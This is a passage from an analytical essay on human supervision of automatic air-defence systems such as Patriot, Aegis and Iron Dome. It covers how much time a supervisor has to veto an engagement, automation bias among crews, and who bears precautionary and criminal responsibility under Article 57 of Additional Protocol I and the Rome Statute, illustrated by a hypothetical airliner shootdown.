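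*Iron Dome* is harder to classify as in-the-loop or on-the-loop. Its computer predicts where a rocket will land and may recommend letting it fall if it threatens nothing important, which saves interceptors. SIPRI thinks the choice between the two modes depends on the threat and the circumstances. *Losing Humanity* described the human role in such systems as accepting or overriding the computer's plan within seconds, if there was a role at all. "Accepting" suggests an in-the-loop weapon and "overriding" an on-the-loop one. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots placed Iron Dome and Phalanx within the bounds of meaningful human control because they attack munitions, operate within tight limits and allow an override. Drone Wars thinks this judgment overlooks the problems crews face. None of these accounts establishes which mode Israeli crews normally use, so a flat statement that Iron Dome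 is in or on the loop deserves suspicion. The predicted landing point would at least show a supervisor whether an object threatens anything important, but the computer would also predict a landing point for an aircraft it had mistaken for a rocket.

Aegis connects a warship's radars to its weapons. SIPRI reports that crews reserve its fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, which fits Schieman's account of how the Navy uses it. Otherwise a human orders the shot. The ship's officers can see more than a Phalanx crew would, including whether an aircraft is climbing and what kind of signal it sends. Officers with this information can still make the wrong decision. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner although, by SIPRI's account, Aegis had correctly shown it climbing.

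The fullest account of the Patriot system is *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, who was an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and had more than 35 years' experience with the Army's air-defence missiles. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, and the crew can still abort a missile in flight. The crew sees how the radar has classified each object and has to add outside information and context. But Hawley complains that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement under way.

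In 2003, after a Patriot battery had shot down an allied aircraft in Iraq, commanders tried to add a human check. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made the launchers ready. This gave them a second look, but it also meant that an order to get ready was in effect an order to fire. An officer who did not know or remember this gave the order to get ready, and the battery destroyed a second allied aircraft. The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defence. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. They put the approver outside the crew, and Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to request authorization.

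Even the 2003 configuration is in dispute. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) states that the crews were "in the loop" and kept the final decision to fire. Hawley, who led the Army's effort to improve vigilance after the losses, describes batteries in automatic mode. His account is more detailed and closer to the events, so it deserves more weight. If he is right, the crews were supervising the system, and later writers have wrongly described them as approving its engagements.

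### How many seconds there are

A simple calculation gives the most time that a supervisor could have:

time available = (distance at detection − distance at the last useful interception point) ÷ target speed − system delay

Suppose the airfield battery detects an object 20 kilometres away and must destroy it before it comes within 2 kilometres. At 250 metres per second, about the speed of an airliner at cruising height, the object covers those 18 kilometres in 72 seconds. At 700 metres per second, it takes about 26 seconds.

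The system needs some of that time to launch after it detects a target. SIPRI gives 6 seconds from detection to launch for the Rapier, a British missile system. Drone Wars reports about the same for several other close-in weapons, including the Dutch Goalkeeper gun and the Russian Pantsir, and 9 to 10 seconds for the Russian S-400. Both compiled these figures from open sources, and Drone Wars warns that its entries are indicative. A 6-second delay leaves 66 seconds for the first object and about 20 for the second. The time falls quickly if the system detects the object at a shorter distance, as when a missile flies low and stays below the radar's horizon until late.

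| Distance at detection | Time left at 250 m/s | Time left at 700 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 66 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 10 km | 26 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 5 km | 6 seconds | None |

*Illustration with a last useful interception point at 2 km and a system delay of 6 seconds.*

These figures are upper limits because they count from when the radar detects the object, while the veto window starts only when the supervisor could see that something is wrong. If a friendly fighter flying at 250 metres per second looks exactly like a missile until it levels off 8 kilometres out, he has 24 seconds, before subtracting any delay.

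It also assumes that the battery waits as long as it safely can, which an automatic mode need not do. A battery that launches 6 seconds after detection gives its supervisor less than 6 seconds to prevent the launch, however slowly the object is flying. After the launch, he needs a way to abort the interceptor, which a Patriot crew has. A gun crew can stop firing but can't recall the rounds already in the air. A commander could give the supervisor more time by having the battery fire later, but it would then lose the chance to take a second shot if the first one missed.

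Some weapons leave a supervisor practically no time to intervene. Active protection systems on tanks detect an incoming anti-tank missile and fire at it. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 metres away. SIPRI concludes that a human has far too little time to authorize or supervise a shot, even though the tank's crew can override the system or shut it down, as with an on-the-loop weapon.

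### How long a person needs

Most published times are machine response times. Drone Wars uses a system's response time as a proxy for the quality of human control, partly because that figure is available, and asks whether anyone could deliberate about a target in six seconds. The question is reasonable, but a system's response time doesn't measure how long a person takes to decide.

In the Uber crash, an attentive driver could have stopped in time with only about two seconds to react. But that driver would have been looking at a person on a lit road and would have known at once what to do. The supervisor at the airfield has to work out that a symbol is wrong, perhaps from a speed and a rate of descent, and then decide whether his doubt justifies leaving the airfield exposed.

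If the supervisor wants to call the control tower and the call takes half a minute, he would still have time to act in the 66-second case. In the 20-second case, the interceptor would launch while he was on the phone, so he would need the answer before the object appeared, for example from a notice that a damaged fighter was coming home. Six seconds might be enough to act on such a notice, but it would rarely be enough to decide without any prior information.

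### What he needs besides time

A supervisor with a full minute to decide can still fail to stop a wrong engagement if all his information comes from the weapon system. SIPRI explains that crews generally enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into their systems to mark zones where it is safe to attack. If someone enters the wrong flight path, the computer relies on it, and so does a supervisor who checks the screen against the same data. A friend-or-foe reply can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply doesn't show that it is hostile. The supervisor needs an independent source, such as the tower, another unit's radar or a lookout who can see the aircraft.

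*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) presents a mathematical model of people working with automated systems that covers both kinds of loop. It assumes that the human combines the machine's classification with information of his own and can always override the machine. A useful supervisor fits these assumptions, but a supervisor at a real console may have no information of his own, and the time to override may already have run out.

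A supervisor also needs a reason to doubt the machine. Drone Wars would require supervisors to understand the situation around them and how a system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, and to be able to scrutinize the machine's choices. The known weaknesses matter most because they give the supervisor something specific to look for. A crew that has learned that the computer tends to mistake steeply descending fighters for missiles should look again at a steep descent with no friendly reply, but a crew that has learned only that the system is reliable will take the same track as confirmation of a missile. Training alone may not prevent this, since Kahn and colleagues found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

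Finally, the supervisor needs the authority to stop the engagement and a control for doing so. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* argues that there must be guidelines on when an operator may override an engagement, because the operator may be facing an enemy weapon that will not stop. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on how the US Army commands soldiers and machines together, cites a framework by Boutin and Woodcock that calls for explicit, validated rules of use and engagement. Without such rules, a supervisor may use up the available seconds deciding whether a doubt is strong enough to justify stopping. If the only control switches off the whole system, the supervisor must also weigh the risk of hitting one doubtful track against the risk of letting real missiles through.

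Time and information combine in a simple way:

chance of a successful veto ≤ chance of noticing the error × chance of acting in time once he has noticed it

A supervisor's chance of stopping a wrong engagement is at most his chance of noticing the error multiplied by his chance of acting in time if he does. It may be lower because a superior might overrule him or the abort might fail. If he has a 40% chance of noticing the error and, with a minute left, a 90% chance of acting in time, he will stop at most 36% of wrong engagements. With 20 seconds left and a 50% chance of acting in time, the limit falls to 20%. A faster stop button improves only his chance of acting in time, so even a perfect one could not raise his success above 40%. More time may also help him notice the error, but only if there is some sign of it for him to see.

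In an invented example, a captain who runs automatic fire beside an air route for six hours a day has roughly a one in ten chance of firing at an airliner in a month. A supervisor who stopped 36% of wrong engagements would reduce that to about one in fifteen. That reduction is worth having, but it would not justify target criteria that the captain would otherwise have thought too broad.

### What long monitoring did to Patriot crews

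Hawley's account of Patriot, which runs from the late 1970s to 2017, bears mainly on whether a supervisor is likely to notice a wrong engagement. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system designed to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, in a more crowded sky where misidentification is more likely, and its rules handled ambiguous cases badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it anyway against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, because ballistic missiles left too little time for anything else. The Army came to trust the mode, and Hawley argued unsuccessfully for more caution in 1992.

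In 2004 Major General Michael Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews vigilant during "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer combined earlier research on automation with the laboratory's study of the 2003 losses. People find it very hard to stay alert for long periods when nothing unusual happens. Automation gives them less to do but more indications to watch, and a long run of correct results makes them skip checks. When something goes wrong, they are slower to detect it and take over than people who have been doing the work themselves, and over the years they lose the skills they would need.

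These effects lower both of the probabilities being multiplied. Hawley concludes that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He adds that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

Hawley's evidence has limits, partly because he wrote as an insider who had warned of the problem. His general account of why crews fail makes it plausible that they would have a low chance of noticing a wrong track, but he doesn't estimate that chance. He says that specialists in his field can predict the kinds of error well but their timing and number poorly. He also studied the Army's Patriot crews, and another service with a different system and habits might do better.

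After 2003 the Army added oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications, and crews came to accept that the system can be wrong. But in 2017 Hawley still thought training was too short and saw crews leave their jobs before they became truly proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. We cannot tell from his account how crews who trained later would perform.

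*"New" Challenges for Future C2* is more recent and more optimistic. It holds that standard procedures now give Army commanders an acceptable, though not absolute, level of meaningful human control. This claim concerns command procedures and leaves open whether a person at a console will notice one wrong symbol late in a shift. Hawley complained that the military had long considered its requirement of "positive human control" met when there was little more than a "warm body" at the control station. To show that supervisors now do better, a military would have to test them over long shifts with wrong tracks planted among correct ones, and count how many wrong engagements they stopped in time.

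### Where a veto is realistic

A supervisor's veto is most likely to work against a slow object in an almost empty sky. Suppose one track appears 20 kilometres from the airfield at 250 metres per second, and the battery holds fire for as long as it safely can. The supervisor has about a minute, a direct line to the tower and the authority to stop the shot himself. If he is paying attention, he could probably save the fighter.

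When the sky is quiet, the supervisor has the most time for each track, but he may not be paying attention, because Hawley found that vigilance fades over long empty hours. Shorter watches may help. An alarm for each new track may also help, if there are few enough tracks that he doesn't learn to ignore it. The battery could also be set to fire only after he has looked at the track and agreed, but that would make it an in-the-loop weapon, which is usually the better choice when there is a minute to spare.

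In the illustration, a single fast object leaves the supervisor about 20 seconds, and much less if the radar detects it late. He can veto the engagement in that time if he already has the decisive information, such as a notice of a returning aircraft on that heading, and if the rules specify how to respond. A veto is unlikely if he has to ask someone. In busy airspace the objects may be slow, but he has to divide his attention among dozens of tracks, and most of the minute may pass before he looks at the one about to be wrongly engaged.

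A veto on individual engagements is unrealistic in a saturation attack, when an enemy sends more missiles at once than the defence can easily handle. A Phalanx can reportedly track six targets at once, according to Watts. If all six were fast and the crew had 20 seconds, it would have about three seconds for each. The S-400 can reportedly engage 36 targets at once, which would leave about half a second for each in the same 20 seconds. In October 2023 Hamas launched a larger attack, firing many thousands of rockets and simple missiles at Israel and overwhelming Iron Dome, according to The Conway Daily Sun.

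Hawley criticizes automatic fire but accepts it here, because operators who had to approve each shot, or who supervised too closely, could be overwhelmed and might restrict the system too much for it to defend them.

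## Who owes the precautions of Article 57 when a weapon engages automatically

A crew that leaves its battery in automatic mode, even if it does so because it cannot approve shots fast enough, still has legal duties towards any civilians the battery might hit. The main ones are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. It is usually easy to tell who owes these duties when a person orders each shot, but when the battery fires by itself, lawyers disagree about when the attack takes place, and therefore about who must take the precautions and when.

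Because these rules protect civilians, an airliner is a better test of them than the allied fighter.

### What the two articles require

Article 57 begins with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians in military operations. Some lawyers have read it as a preamble with no legal force of its own. A post on the ICRC's law blog (2018) rejects that reading, partly because the word "shall" makes the duty binding. Since "military operations" is a wider term than "attack", the duty plausibly applies to people who never plan an attack, such as an officer who decides how long each supervisor stays at the console.

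Paragraph 2(a) is more specific and addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and methods that, as far as feasible, avoid or at least minimize civilian harm, and must not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

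When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in January 1998, it attached declarations, which the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998) reprints. One defines "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking account of all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. Under this definition, it is nearly always feasible to check the civil flight schedule before switching a battery to automatic, but it is not feasible to send an aircraft to look at a track that will arrive in 20 seconds.

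An early draft of the rule would have required attackers to ensure that they had identified targets correctly, but the British delegate objected that nobody could meet an absolute obligation. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) concludes that attackers owe a proper effort to verify targets, not a correct result. The destruction of an airliner is therefore not enough to prove that anyone broke the rule.

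Paragraph 2(b) applies later and requires an attack to be "cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. It doesn't specify who must do this. According to Sari, the drafters treated those who launch an attack separately from those who plan it because the planners' information might prove partly wrong or the situation might have changed. An outline in the ICRC's online casebook makes the same division, listing cancellation as a general duty and verification as an additional duty for those who plan or decide on attacks.

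These precautions apply only to attacks, which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A battery that shoots at incoming missiles is therefore attacking, even when it is defending an airfield.

Article 49(3) applies these rules to warfare that may affect civilians on land, and mostly leaves the existing law of sea and air warfare unchanged. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57(4) separately requires each side to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid losing civilian lives. A warship that shoots down an airliner over the ocean falls more naturally under that standard than under paragraph 2. "Reasonable" is probably a little less demanding than "everything feasible", but it is hard to see how a check as easy as reading a flight schedule could be feasible and not reasonable.

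### How senior the person must be

At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland argued that the duties in paragraph 2 could concern only "the higher grades of the military hierarchy", and Austria took a similar view. Switzerland entered a reservation to the paragraph when it ratified the Protocol in 1982 and withdrew the reservation in 2005.

Most states no longer limit the precautions to senior commanders, according to Sari. Under such a limit, the crew of an air-defence battery might owe no precautions, and all the duties would fall on headquarters staff who had never seen the screen. The British military manual extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief down to "single soldiers opening fire on their own initiative", and the test is whether the person has any discretion in how the attack is carried out. In a speech published by the International Institute of Humanitarian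 Law in Sanremo, IIHL (2021), the speaker also found no basis in the text for a minimum rank. He said the duty falls on anyone with the authority and the practical capability to take the precaution.

Under the British test, an approver clearly qualifies, because she can refuse each shot. An activator who chooses the hours and the target criteria qualifies too. The supervisor is a harder case, because he didn't plan the attack and makes no positive decision to engage. But if he has a minute to consider a track and may stop the shot on his own authority, he has some discretion over how the attack proceeds, and one could argue that he is deciding upon it. If he has only two seconds, he has no meaningful discretion.

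### When the attack begins

Suppose the battery has been in automatic mode since noon and fires at 3:20. The attack began either at noon, when the activator turned the switch, or when the battery selected a particular track.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) acknowledges that opinions diverge and proposes an answer that combines the two views. Each engagement counts as a separate attack, but every attack starts when the weapon is activated. Whoever activates it must therefore assess in advance every strike that could occur throughout the area and period in which it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on targets, area and time.

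It gives two reasons for choosing activation. First, the law requires humans to make the legal assessments, and since nobody intervenes after activation, they can only do so beforehand. Second, the amended protocol on mines, part of the 1980 treaty under which the Geneva talks are held, applies several rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine.

The first reason fits an out-of-the-loop weapon well but an on-the-loop weapon less well. A supervised battery has a human present after activation, and the ICRC itself notes that users of supervised close-in defences can cancel or suspend an attack. If a supervisor can judge a track after activation, not every human assessment has to be complete beforehand.

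The mine comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. Diego Mauri, whom Sari discusses, starts from Article 49 and the official commentary's treatment of mine-laying, and concludes that a weapon attacks when it releases force against a selected target. SIPRI researchers Vincent Boulanin, Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac found that if an attack begins once the weapon directly endangers someone, that moment could defensibly be when the system starts matching sensor data to its target profiles, when it identifies a possible target, or when it selects one.

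If each engagement is an attack, someone apparently has to verify each target. Sari bases his argument on the wording of Article 57, which requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked" and so refers to particular objects. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't establish whether the object a sensor has detected is a rocket launcher or a lorry. Courts have judged human attackers in the same way. In Dragomir Milošević (2009), the appeals judges of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to decide whether attacks were lawful from the character of the zones where they took place, and required proof about the people targeted in specific incidents. By analogy, the person who activated the weapon couldn't defend a shot merely by saying that the sky over the airfield was a military zone.

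Sari infers that nobody can finish verifying at noon, because there is no particular object to verify yet. Part of the duty therefore cannot be met until the battery selects a track.

Some authors require a human judgment about each target. Richard Moyes, of the British organization Article 36, argues that a machine cannot identify and attack an objective unless people apply legal judgment and control to an attack on that objective at that time. On-the-loop weapons would pass this test only where a supervisor actually judged each track. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti conclude more generally that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot exercise the discretion that the law demands. Jonathan Kwik attributes much of the disagreement about whether these weapons are lawful to different ideas of what one attack covers, and observes that counting every firing as an attack would practically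 rule them out.

Other authors accept criteria set beforehand as a way to verify targets. William Boothby, a former British air force lawyer, thinks Article 57 leaves open whether a human or a machine carries out the precautions. Marco Sassòli, a Swiss authority on the law of armed conflict, holds that the rules address humans, who can be far away in time and place if they set the weapon's parameters and make sure it has the information to apply them. Sari also accepts such criteria, and argues against the ICRC that if only humans may verify targets, and they can never verify a target nobody has found yet, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim.

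Sari is persuasive about what needs verifying, but it is less certain that a machine can do the verifying. Damian Copeland objects that words in the Protocol such as "doubt" seem to presuppose a human mind. Sari replies that a system implements the rule on doubt if it holds fire whenever its confidence is too low. That works when the system's confidence reliably indicates whether it is right. But if an airliner meets every criterion for a missile, the system will misidentify it with high confidence, and the confidence threshold won't stop the system from firing.

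He also accepts a limit on delegation close to the one Schmitt and Thurnher place on commanders, but derives it from the duty to verify. If people could verify a target more reliably than the machine could, and the delay would not be too great a military disadvantage, doing "everything feasible" requires people to verify it.

| Configuration | If the attack begins at activation | If the attack begins when the weapon selects a target |
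|---|---|---|
| In-the-loop | The approver verifies each target, because the battery cannot select and fire without her; planners choose the weapon and the setting | The approver verifies each target; planners choose the weapon and the setting |
| On-the-loop | Planners and the activator assess every possible engagement in advance; anyone able to stop the weapon must do so if an error becomes apparent | A supervisor verifies each track if he can; otherwise the criteria must do it, and planners and the activator answer for whether they are good enough |
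| Out-of-the-loop | Planners and the activator assess everything in advance, and nobody can cancel afterwards | The criteria must verify each target; on the stricter view, the use is unlawful |

The duty to cancel also depends on when the attack begins. If it began at noon, a warning at three o'clock that civil flights are coming closer could require the crew to suspend it, even with nothing on the screen. If it begins when the battery selects a track, paragraph 2(b) may apply for only a few seconds. The general duty of constant care would still give the crew a reason to act on the warning at three, so the difference between the two readings is smaller than it looks.

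### What the law asks of the supervisor

The supervisor's clearest duty is in paragraph 2(b), whatever the answer about timing. The United Kingdom declared that this duty binds only people with "the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack". That is one state's understanding and does not amend the text. The speaker at Sanremo applied nearly the same test to precautions in general.

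A supervisor may lack the authority to stop an engagement. If he needs his commander's permission, the duty to stop it is mainly the commander's, and the supervisor's part is to alert the commander quickly. If supervisors must refer every doubt to a distant headquarters, the legal duty moves there too, although headquarters may be the worst place from which to act on it.

The supervisor may lack the *practical possibility* of stopping an engagement. He lacks it if he can use his veto only after the interceptor has struck, or if the stop button works in time but he has no time to form a reason to press it. The declaration doesn't specify how long a person needs, so whether he had the practical possibility depends on the veto window in each engagement. Failure to press a working stop button therefore doesn't prove that the supervisor broke Article 57.

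Something must also have *become apparent* to him. The duty to verify and the duty to cancel treat doubt very differently. Take the earlier supervisor who sees an object turning slowly and ought to put the chance that it is an airliner at about one in eleven. States disagree about how much doubt a planner may leave unresolved, as Sari shows:

- The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol requires planners to ask for more information even if the doubt is slight, which one chance in eleven surely exceeds.
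- Norway's manual allows an attack on something that is more likely than not a lawful target, so the battery could fire.
- France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and ten chances in eleven may or may not amount to that.
- The United Kingdom gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial. Its 1998 declaration on doubt about whether a person is a civilian adds that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops.

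These thresholds apply to people who are verifying a target. A supervisor whose only duty is to cancel has a lower threshold, because paragraph 2(b) requires him to act only when an error becomes apparent, and a one-in-eleven chance of error hardly meets that test. He could let the battery fire and kill everyone on an airliner without breaching the paragraph.

That seems the right result for the supervisor, but a military could give its supervisors so little time that none of them ever owed the duty to cancel. On the British reading, no supervisor would then be in breach, and paragraph 2(b) would not protect the passengers. The duty in paragraph 2(a) to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm prevents this. If planners could have delayed the battery's fire by ten seconds or narrowed its criteria without an unacceptable military disadvantage, the supervisor's inability to cancel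 is their failure. The ICRC wants a new treaty to make this explicit by requiring effective supervision and timely intervention.

### The American position

The United States signed the Protocol but has never ratified it, so Article 57 does not bind it as a treaty. Verification is also a rule of customary law, which binds states even if they have not signed a treaty, and the Pentagon's Law of War Manual contains a version of it. Under the manual, attackers must confirm that the person or object is the intended target, and the first precaution it lists is reviewing the accuracy and reliability of the supporting information. Attackers may act on a good-faith belief that the target is lawful, but not on mere speculation.

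On autonomous weapons, the manual holds that the rules on attacks place duties on persons and not on weapons, which cannot hold a duty. American lawyers can therefore let software find and match a target without conceding that the software is obeying or breaking the law. This is close to Sari's position that machines may carry out tasks for which humans remain legally answerable. The manual's principle doesn't settle which human is answerable, because it applies to the planner, the activator and the supervisor.

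### An airliner near the airfield

The battery from the earlier example now guards its airfield during a war between two parties to the Protocol. A civil air route passes 40 kilometres to the north. In the morning, staff at brigade headquarters set the battery to engage any fast object that descends towards the airfield without a friendly reply. At noon the battery commander switches on the automatic mode until six. At twenty past three an airliner with smoke in the cabin and a dead transponder leaves the route and heads for the nearest runway, the one the battery protects. The pilot has radioed the tower. The battery fires six seconds after the radar detects the aircraft, killing everyone on board.

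The shot was an attack, because the term includes defensive fire. The battery stood on land but the victims were in the air, so a defence lawyer could argue that only the standard in Article 57(4) protected them. That argument is weaker here than it would be at sea, because wreckage from a battle over an airfield can fall on people below, which brings in the rules for warfare affecting civilians on land. The argument might matter for a burdensome precaution, but the ones at issue here were easy to take.

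*The headquarters staff* planned the attack on either reading. They chose criteria that an airliner in trouble could meet, in a place where such an airliner would look for a runway. The ICRC calls it an indiscriminate attack to set a weapon to engage a type of military vehicle where one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. The airfield case is less clear because emergency diversions are much rarer than civilian traffic on a road. But a diversion was still foreseeable, and the staff could have excluded slower objects from automatic fire. If enemy missiles were always much faster than airliners, this would have weakened the defence very little. If some flew at about the same speed, it might have left the airfield open to attack, and the broad criteria may have been the best the staff could do.

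The staff could also have compared the criteria with what they were supposed to detect. Sari contrasts the Harpy, which finds radars by the emissions that make them radars, with weapons that classify objects by substitute features and are only as reliable as those features. A steep descent and a missing radio reply are substitutes of this sort, because they are common in missiles but do not make something a missile.

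*The battery commander* decided upon the attack when she turned the switch. Before noon she could have read the civil flight schedule, though it would not have listed an emergency. It would have been more useful to arrange for the tower to warn the battery about any aircraft in distress, and for the crew to suspend automatic fire when it did. The tower knew about the smoke while the battery was still searching for targets. If nobody had connected the tower to the battery, that is probably the clearest breach in the case, and it doesn't depend on when the attack began. On the activation reading, she failed to allow for a foreseeable change, and on the engagement reading, she relied on criteria to verify the track when she could have supplied information that would have corrected them. The supervisor's veto does not count among her precautions if she knew that he would have no time to use it.

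If she had set up the warning but the tower's telephone operator had forgotten to call, she might have done everything feasible. Sassòli's condition is that the humans make sure the weapon has the information it needs, so attention would then turn to the tower.

*The supervisor* had less than six seconds before the launch, with one track, no transponder signal and no call. He could not have rung the tower and heard the answer in that time, so on the British understanding he had no practical possibility of cancelling. Nothing that would have required him to cancel had become apparent to him either, so he did not breach paragraph 2(b).

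Small changes in the facts would alter that. Suppose the tower called five seconds after the launch, when the interceptor was still ten seconds from the airliner, and the console let the supervisor abort it in flight. He would then know what the aircraft was and be able to save it, so he would be in breach if he let the interceptor continue. If the console had no abort control, the call would come too late for him to owe anything. His legal position would therefore depend on a feature of the console that he did not choose.

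If the battery had been in-the-loop, the approver would have decided on this particular attack and owed the duty to verify. If it was safe to wait ten more seconds for the tower's call, she should have waited. If it wasn't, the headquarters staff would have to explain why they had made her responsible for verifying targets without giving her the means to do it.

Everyone involved may have taken all feasible precautions, in which case nobody breached Article 57, even though the airliner was lost. A failure to take those precautions would breach the article but would not be enough for a criminal conviction.

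## Whom criminal and military law can reach in each configuration

Neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to neglect precautions, as Bo, Bruun and Boulanin explain in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a SIPRI study. In the airliner case, a prosecutor could at most use the lack of a link to the tower as evidence that the battery commander meant to hit civilians.

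No court can try a machine, so to prove a war crime, the prosecutor has to tie a person to the attack and show what that person knew or intended.

### What the activator knew

Article 8 of the Rome Statute makes it a crime to direct attacks intentionally against civilians. Article 30, reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, sets the general standard of intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Killing civilians therefore doesn't have to be her aim. An activator who sets a battery to fire at every aircraft in a corridor that airliners use all day may want to hit only bombers, but she knows that the battery will destroy airliners too.

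The word "will" sets a high standard. The warship's captain had a roughly one in ten chance of firing at an airliner in a month, so she could have known that civilians might die, but not that they would.

Article 85 of Additional Protocol I instead covers attacks on civilians that are made "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury. According to the ICRC's commentary, "wilfully" includes recklessness, which means being uncertain of a result but accepting that it may happen. It excludes ordinary negligence. The Yugoslavia tribunal took the same view in its judgments against Pavle Strugar and Radovan Karadžić, which Bo and colleagues cite. On this reading, the captain might be guilty if she had read the storm forecast and ignored it. The ICC would probably not convict her on the same facts, since many scholars conclude that Article 30 of its statute excludes recklessness.

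*Dolus eventualis*, a concept from continental European law, lies between intent and recklessness. It covers someone who foresees that a forbidden result is likely and reconciles herself to it. The ICC's judges have wavered over whether it is enough for criminal responsibility. Badar recounts in *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute* that a pre-trial chamber read it into Article 30 in January 2007, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. In September 2008 the same chamber avoided relying on it in another Congolese case.

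Marta Bo, an international lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague who co-wrote the SIPRI study, examines the wider reading in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021). If recklessness or *dolus eventualis* were enough for *mens rea* (the guilty mind that a crime requires), courts could better deal with a person who knowingly accepts that an AI-assisted attack may kill civilians. But she thinks this would help only in specific circumstances. In most cases where humans and machines select targets together, the human would not meet even the lower standard, because the machine changes what the human perceives and understands.

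This is a serious limit, because a person can only accept a risk she has noticed. An activator whose battery has never misclassified an aircraft may not think about the risk to airliners at all. Bo and colleagues note that her knowledge would be easier to prove if she had used the battery outside the conditions in its manual, since the manual would have stated the battery's limits. The wider reading would cover an activator who saw the danger and ignored it, but not one who was complacent.

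An approver is in a similar position. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) includes a human who relies on an algorithm among the cases in which nobody may have the necessary guilty mind. An approver who consents to a shot because the screen shows a missile intends to destroy a missile. If the target is something else, she has made a mistake, and her power to approve the shot does not make that mistake a war crime.

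### Mistakes about the target

Under either treaty, a prosecutor also has to show that the attack was *directed* against civilians, and nobody directed the battery against the airliner. The attack might be better described as indiscriminate, meaning one that strikes military and civilian objects without distinction. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that neither treaty defines a separate war crime for indiscriminate attacks that violate the rule of distinction. Courts have instead treated them as attacks on civilians, as the Yugoslavia tribunal did and as the ICC did in the case of the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda. Bo considers this awkward, because an indiscriminate attack usually involves risking harm to civilians rather than aiming at them.

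The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller doubts that autonomous weapons widen the gap in accountability. A soldier who attacks a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank has committed no war crime, even if it turns out to be a bus. Heller argues that the gap left by machine errors is troubling only if it is larger than the one human soldiers already leave, and he expects machines to misidentify fewer targets. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that the existing gap isn't inevitable. She thinks that calling something a "mistake" can hide failures throughout the system, and that comparing human errors with machine errors makes little sense when each causes the other.

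Heller describes the present law accurately, and much of Bo's reply concerns how the law should change. But Bo's point about mixed errors matters in the airliner case. The supervisor, the battery commander and the headquarters staff could each truthfully say that they had not deliberately chosen to endanger the airliner. A court that examined them one at a time might acquit them all without considering how their decisions combined.

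Bo notes that, when she wrote, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system. Any claim about what a court would do is therefore a prediction.

### The supervisor who did not press stop

A further difficulty is that the treaties define these crimes with verbs such as "directing" and "launching", and a supervisor hasn't launched anything. Whether failing to stop an attack can count as committing the crime is disputed. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability* (2023) asks whether a failure to suspend an autonomous attack expected to harm civilians could amount to a deliberate attack on them.

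Most national legal systems treat a failure to act as equivalent to an act if the person had a duty to prevent the harm. Article 86 of the Protocol also requires states to repress grave breaches that result from such failures. The drafters of the Rome Statute dropped a general rule of this kind from the text, and scholars disagree about the effect of the omission. Bo adds that liability for failing to act seems to be limited to crimes defined by their result. That limit suits the Protocol, which requires death or injury, better than the Statute, which punishes directing the attack whether or not anyone dies.

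Even where the law accepts such a charge, the supervisor must have had enough control to suspend the attack. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* (2023), a summary of another article by Bo, compares him to someone who sees a person drowning and could easily have saved them. The supervisor in the airliner case lacked that control because he had less than six seconds and no sign of what the aircraft was.

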